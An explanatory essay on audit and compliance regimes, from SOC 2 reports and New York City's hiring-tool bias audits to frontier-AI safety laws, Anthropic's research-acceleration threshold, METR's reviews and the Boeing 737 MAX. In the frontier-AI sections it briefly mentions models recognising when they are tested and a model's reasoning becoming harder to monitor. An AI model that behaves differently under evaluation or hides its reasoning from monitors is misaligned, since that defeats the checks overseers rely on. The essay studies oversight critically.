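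Compliance software vendors refer clients to accounting firms and promise reports in weeks or even hours. An accounting firm that objects to the timetable risks losing the vendor's future referrals as well as the client. In the Journal of Accountancy, a director at Schellman complained that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and even the critics like being able to pull evidence straight from a client's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots.

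Customers could correct much of this by reading the reports, but many need one only because a contract or purchasing form requires it. A bad report meets that requirement just as well as a thorough one, so their suppliers have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

There is still a good case for letting the supplier pay for the audit. If 300 customers each sent their own auditor for a week, the visits would take almost six years back to back. One shared report is much cheaper, and the supplier can discover gaps it didn't know about while preparing for it.

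A certificate from a careful auditor makes it more likely that a supplier's controls are sound. Suppose 100 suppliers apply, and 70 of them have sound controls. The auditor passes 63 of those 70 and mistakenly passes six of the other 30. A buyer who picks a certified supplier at random then has a 91% chance (63 out of 69) of getting a sound one, compared with 70% without certificates. If the auditor passes everyone, the chance falls back to 70%. The certificates look the same in both cases, and suppliers with weak controls have the most to gain from finding a lenient auditor.

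### Who checks the auditor

Accreditation is the main safeguard for ISO certificates. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can examine whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate and confirm the accreditation with that body.

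SOC 2 relies on professional licensing instead. For example, the New York State Education Department (2026) lists audits among the services that require independent licensees. The AICPA also requires firms in its peer review programme to have another firm review their work every three years.

Peer reviewers could miss copied reports when they looked at only one file. The risk assessment may look plausible and the sample size sensible, and the copying shows only when the same risk assessment appears in another client's file. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to this, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where a firm's timetables look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now compare several of its SOC 2 files, often about five. If the work doesn't meet professional standards, the firm may have to change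 its quality management or let an outsider review finished audits, a fairly mild penalty given that it may have signed hundreds of reports since its last review.

Legal liability is supposed to add a stronger deterrent. State boards can discipline accountants, and under the AICPA's code an accountant who endorses a vendor's false claims can be liable for them. But an injured person has to know that an audit existed, get hold of a report that only certain people may read, and show that a better audit would have prevented the loss. Suing whoever lost the data is usually easier. After the Mercor breach, one class action filed on 1 April named only Mercor, not LiteLLM or Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

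Buyers can do some checking themselves before anything goes wrong. Journal of Accountancy suggests asking about the accounting firm's size, its peer review results and how it chose its samples. A report that relies heavily on "inquiry" deserves suspicion, because it means the auditor mostly took the client's word. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random from their own trust page and check whether each has current evidence. A large customer could ask its supplier to do the same while the customer watches.

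The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, developed with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and expects to launch it fully in early 2027. If insurers come to rely on such certificates to set premiums, they will lose money when a certificate is wrong, which would give someone other than the supplier a reason to read the report.

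## A bias-audit law in practice: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, whereas SOC 2 reports are seldom public. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses AI or statistical models to score, rank or sort people for a job or promotion. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

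*Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), summarises the duties. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

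The notice has to tell candidates what the tool assesses and how to ask for a different selection process. But the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability. A candidate who distrusts the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The final rule of the DCWP (2023) prescribes the calculation. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate for the group that does best:

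impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median score.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an employer is choosing between two tools:

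| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Selection rates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 50 | 40 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Second tool | 50 | 20 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 |

Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The first tool just meets that threshold, and the second is far below it.

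Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can use either tool once it has met the audit, publication and notice requirements. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.4 has no basis in the law for failing the tool. Other discrimination laws may still forbid the second tool. A separate body, the New York City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own discrimination laws.

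The ratio can also mislead when few people apply or when most applicants advance. If ten men and ten women apply, and five men and four women advance, the ratio is 0.8. If one fewer woman advances, it drops to 0.6. If 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women advance from an easy first round, the ratio is high, at 0.92, even though the tool rejects five times as many women as men.

### Employers that publish nothing

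In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

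The study can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or put the audit on a page the students didn't find. The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell students, and 124 of the sampled employers had no open job in New York City at the time. The law was also only a few months old.

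Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants don't see how an employer weights its hiring criteria. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software and give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives interviews and references 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives interviews 45% and references 15%, so the law probably doesn't apply.

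When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

An employer with a bad result also has a financial reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Suppose an employer estimates a 2% chance of that maximum fine if it hides a ratio of 0.4, and a 5% chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit if it publishes the ratio. Hiding it has an expected cost of about $11,000, compared with $250,000 for publishing it.

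The published figures are consistent with this kind of selection. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, do not meet the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The study is based on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners, so it shows that employers sometimes withhold audits but not how often.

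### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job, and think they probably missed some. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has filed complaints about hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

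In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study's finding of only nine low ratios out of 386, because 53% is a share of audits, not of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of reports that long will contain at least one low ratio.

Missing demographic data makes even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios.

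Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the published ratio is 0.9. Another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the women's rate could move if all 20 were women, keeping the men's rate at 0.5:

| | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 were women and the tool rejected them | 45 ÷ 120 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
| All 20 were women and the tool advanced them | 65 ÷ 120 = 0.54 | 1.08 |

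The true ratio could therefore be above or below 0.8. When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Both percentages describe what the data can't rule out, so neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

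Other audits contained little or no information about real applicants. An auditor may use "test data" if there are too few real results for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. At least one of these audits used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. With enough applicants, random scores produce ratios close to 1 for every group, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

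Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which can combine results from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer has 900 applicants of each sex and advances 450 of each. A second has 100 of each and advances 50 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.4. Combined, the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.94. The second employer could post that figure, and a woman applying there could not tell from it that the tool advances men there at two and a half times the rate of women.

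Readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included. Gerchick and colleagues thought reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely shared results from the same analyses, which the rules may allow. Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. By the law's definition no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors used different comparison groups.

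Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave passes even to tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### What the calculation leaves out

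Even an audit with complete data from one employer would be narrow, because it leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few applicants. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.33 times the men's.

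The audit also doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process. A tool might advance 50 men and 50 women, after which managers hire eight of the men and two of the women. The tool's ratio is 1, but a woman who applied had a quarter of a man's chance of getting the job. Unfairness could also come earlier, for example if the employer advertised mainly where men would see it.

An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool can pick out people who would do the job well. In a comment on the DCWP's draft rules, one critic objected that bias is too complex to reduce to an impact ratio and that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid. Choosing surgeons at random would give excellent ratios but wouldn't identify the good ones. A lifting test for warehouse staff might have a ratio of 0.6 and still measure something the work requires. Under US discrimination law, an employer can defend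 a test with an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, but the city's audit doesn't collect evidence on either point.

### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These included possible problems with the auditors' independence, data and methods, and with how the companies had posted the results.

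The 17 are potential breaches that nobody has fully investigated. The comparison is still informative because both sides looked at the same companies. The city's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review provides no evidence about employers that hadn't.

The DCWP mostly relied on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga said the agency wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue an "education-first approach".

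A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying with the law. Applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, and those who do may struggle to report it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. One test caller was told to complain to the employer in question, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a firm that conducts these bias audits.

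The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes should therefore help most with employers that have already published something.

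### Disclosure as a first step

Wright and colleagues defend the law despite their findings. They think it is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure what their tools do, and ask whether they need them. There is some evidence of this. One employer in their survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them too, even without enforcement. Published audits also gave researchers something to examine, and without them nobody outside the companies could have discovered that an auditor was using random numbers.

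Whether applicants benefit is less clear. An employer that drops its software goes back to human reviewers, who may be more or less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias. Publication was also supposed to help job seekers choose where to apply. The Cornell students often found nothing after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to guide that choice.

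Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. A minimum of 0.8 would rule out the tool that advances 50 men and 20 women. By itself, though, a minimum would give employers another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, or to look for a pooled dataset with a better average. The researchers mainly propose reducing employers' discretion by having the law cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives the result. They also propose that employers file audits in a common repository, where missing ones would be easier to notice.

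Another possibility is a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for results they publish. This would remove one reason to hide a bad ratio, but the women the second tool rejected might lose the evidence they need to sue. A compromise would protect an employer for a few months while it fixes or replaces the tool.

### Enforcement in 2026

The city now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he became known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, pricing algorithms and customer-service chatbots. Levine stressed enforcing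 existing laws in a speech on AI around the end of September, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. However, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported.

Federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In mid-2026 the National Law Review reported that the rescission was due to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain without the guidelines, so rejected applicants could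 still sue.

An employer that publishes a low ratio may now face less risk of action by the EEOC, though it could still face private lawsuits. The city's audits could also become harder to carry out. They use the race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the federal government. In July the EEOC proposed abolishing that report. The city could write the same categories into its own rule, but if employers collected less information about race and sex once the report was gone, auditors would have to leave even more applicants out of their ratios.

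## Laws that hold frontier developers to their own safety frameworks

New York City's hiring law prescribes a calculation but sets no pass mark. The laws on frontier AI leave both the method of assessment and the pass mark to the developer, which writes its own safety framework. Regulators can then hold the developer to that framework.

California's governor signed the first such law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. SB 53 does neither, and a California State Assembly analysis calls its approach "very light-touch". New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Morrison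 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe, large-scale ones. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

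| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind it since 2 August 2026 |
| What the developer must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Its framework and other risk documents | Summaries, where they help to limit risk. The full framework and model reports go to the Commission's AI Office |
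| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, which has to justify them |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | The Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules | The AI Office, and in most cases outside evaluators |
| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish or follow the framework, failing to report a serious incident, or misleading the public | Much the same | Failing to meet the Act's duties. Departing from the code is not an offence in itself |
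| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The strictest duties in both state laws apply only to large developers. California's apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and even the smallest of these takes in more in a day than the maximum penalty of $1 million. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the breach as evidence, than about the fine.

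The AI Office has broader powers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Signatories must also send the office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

### How a developer can comply and leave a risk unaddressed

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus by giving volunteers a laboratory exercise with a harmless substitute. The success rate is 5% without the model and 20% with it.

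The developer could start with a lenient threshold. If its framework requires extra safeguards only when more than 25% of volunteers succeed, the model needs none, even though it has quadrupled the success rate. The developer can publish the threshold and the result honestly and release the model without breaking a promise. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the law doesn't set the thresholds itself. Under the EU code, signatories also specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

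A developer could also leave out a risk. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. If a model's bad advice about medicine doses killed 200 people in a year, one at a time, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law, and the framework wouldn't have to mention the risk. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

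Finally, the developer could revise the framework before a model crosses the threshold. If it expects 30% of volunteers to succeed with its next model, it could raise the limit from 25% to 40% before running the test. California requires the developer to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but does not require anyone to accept the justification.

| Step | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
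|---|---|---|---|
| Set a lenient threshold | Allowed, if the developer discloses how it sets thresholds | Allowed, though the state's rules might narrow this | Allowed only with a justification, which the AI Office can challenge |
| Leave out a risk | Restricted only for the listed kinds of catastrophe | Much the same as in California | Restricted for the four named risks, with a duty to look for others |
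| Revise the framework in time | Allowed, with a published reason | Much the same as in California | Allowed, but the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days |

All three steps leave evidence. Anyone can compare two published versions of a framework and ask why 25% became 40%. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. The laws therefore make these steps more embarrassing for developers, provided somebody reads the documents and understands what changed.

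Other choices, such as how to score refusals, are harder to see. Suppose testers give a model 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. If refusals count as failures, its score is 30%. If testers leave refusals out, the score is 60%, and if they assume the model could have done every task it refused, 80%. With a threshold of 50%, the choice of method determines whether the model needs safeguards. OpenAI chose the most cautious method when it tested GPT-6 Astra, as Martino Lena notes, but the code didn't oblige the company to present this as a choice between two kinds of error. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

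### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any model with high cyberattack capability, and OpenAI hadn't applied them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

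The accusation remains unproven, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public. The dispute reveals a weakness in this kind of law, because a company that writes its own rules can also explain afterwards what they meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not tell them to read frameworks that way, so a vague framework carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one.

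### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would therefore not necessarily violate SB 53, unless the compliance framework contained the same promise or the company misled the public about a catastrophic risk.

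Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that models could improve their successors faster than people can check whether those successors are safe. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power.

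If a threshold is set at twice the baseline rate of progress, the choice of baseline can determine whether a company has passed it. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index in an ordinary period, 15 in its best period before AI helped much, and 24 now. Progress is 2.4 times the ordinary rate but only 1.6 times the best earlier rate, so the company has passed the threshold only if the ordinary period is the baseline.

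Setting the threshold and judging whether the company has reached it are risk management. Anthropic has revised the policy often, and three versions took effect in the ten weeks from 29 April to 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revision alone doesn't show that Anthropic relaxed the policy. Outsiders can check whether it did, because Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions.

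METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has supplied most of the outside assurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR based its agreement mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If Anthropic had only been required to publish an assessment, the February report would have met that requirement despite its inadequate evidence.

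### The August report and METR's assessment

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

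The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

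SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody appears to have accused Anthropic of breaking this rule, and such a case would be hard to win because 1.97 is less than two.

METR's larger study used benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staff interviews, which Anthropic provided from 12 August to 29 October. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The speed-up was about 1.9 times in the main benchmark analysis, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty. METR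 also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, a figure it called subjective.

This doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR compared the current rate with a fixed earlier period, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, read the two documents together and still thought the company had crossed the threshold.

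### What readers could not check

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how to double the speed of AI research would be useful to competitors, including any that took fewer precautions. Keeping such an account secret would also help Anthropic commercially.

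Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers do have some grounds for that trust. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR controlled its own conclusions and could say when a redaction affected an important finding. The terms were weaker for a smaller review METR had published two weeks earlier. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but it could have vetoed publication altogether (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"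 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

But METR depended on Anthropic's consent for all of this. The company could refuse individual requests for data or decline to invite METR back. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the risk reports but hadn't done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz). A regulator with a right to the unredacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without exposing that evidence to competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends that Congress subpoena the full report.

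### The S-1 filing

The public learned from a filing for investors that Anthropic had met its threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares, and US securities law required it to disclose important risks in the filing, called an S-1. In the first amendment to the S-1, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a second amendment, on 10 November, the company said it had determined that the threshold was met. Anthropic based this determination on the overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

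Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Still, someone who read only the system card would have gotten the more reassuring answer.

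The determination was a risk-management decision, and disclosing it to investors was compliance with securities law. METR's reports, published five days earlier, were assurance, and they gave more information about the estimate's uncertainty than either company document. None of these steps shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reaching a threshold doesn't breach SB 53, and Anthropic would breach the law only if it ignored something its compliance framework required.

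### Should developers write their own standards?

The best argument for self-written frameworks is that developers know things regulators don't. METR needed unreleased benchmark scores and weeks of interviews to estimate Anthropic's research speed-up to within a factor of about two. A legislator writing a rule in 2024 would have had none of this information, and might not have thought to regulate the speed of research. A company can also change its framework in weeks, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to change some dates in the AI Act.

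The laws also make some voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test risked only criticism. Under SB 53 it can be sued, and New York will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. But companies now have a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for skipping a test if it wrote "an outside laboratory will test every model before release," but probably not if it wrote "we will consider outside testing where appropriate."

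The main objection is that nobody outside the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Britain's workplace regulator publishes the yearly risk of death it considers intolerable, but neither state law nor the EU code contains a similar figure for frontier AI. People who could die in a biological attack have no say in whether the threshold is 25% or 40%. Competition may also push thresholds up, because a developer that stops at 25% can lose customers to one that doesn't.

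Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. It scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. That score depends on the framework chosen for the analysis, so it carries less weight than the broader question about disclosure.

Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are unrealistic while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the value judgements developers have to make, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each developer would record its choices and its reasons, and the Office could see which companies were outliers. This would make lenient choices easier to challenge but wouldn't forbid them.

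### Mandatory outside testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has agreed to host evaluators unilaterally but wants the slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

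Outside testing has wide support among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about what would work, not measurements of harm prevented. Some newer models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes auditing harder.

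A legal requirement would at least stop evaluators' access from depending on a company's goodwill. Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, but days later Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the public had no control over them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The worry is plausible, because a company with billions in revenue can afford months of testing that might bankrupt a smaller rival. Legislators could limit this effect by exempting small developers from the strictest duties, as both states do, though a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

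The criticism also applies to the current system, in which the largest companies write the thresholds that bind them. Outside testing wouldn't change that if testers only checked each model against its developer's own thresholds. A public authority would have to set the thresholds, choose the testers and pay them, perhaps from a levy that rises with a developer's revenue.

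## How a compliant system can still cause harm

A frontier developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because it wrote the promises itself. But a system can also be dangerous when an experienced public regulator wrote the rules and approved it. Whether a system complies and whether it is safe are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Passenger jets provide an example of each:

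| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | A jet that meets every rule and handles as its pilots expect | The Boeing 737 MAX, which the US regulator certified in 2017 and which crashed twice within five months |
| Not compliant | A well-maintained jet whose airline files an accurate maintenance report a week late | A jet that an airline flies with a sensor it knows is broken |

Some breaches that look like paperwork are more serious than a late report. In March 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed fining Boeing $19.68 million over sensors in 791 aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA alleged that nobody had tested or approved the sensors for use with a display that shows pilots flight information. The display's manufacturer ran the tests afterwards.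 If the sensors passed, the aircraft had been safe but non-compliant for up to five years, though nobody had the evidence to show this before the tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a well-documented case of an approved system that proved deadly. Its approval depended on checks by the manufacturer's own staff and on people being able to catch the software's mistakes. Both also matter for AI systems, although the software in this case wasn't AI.

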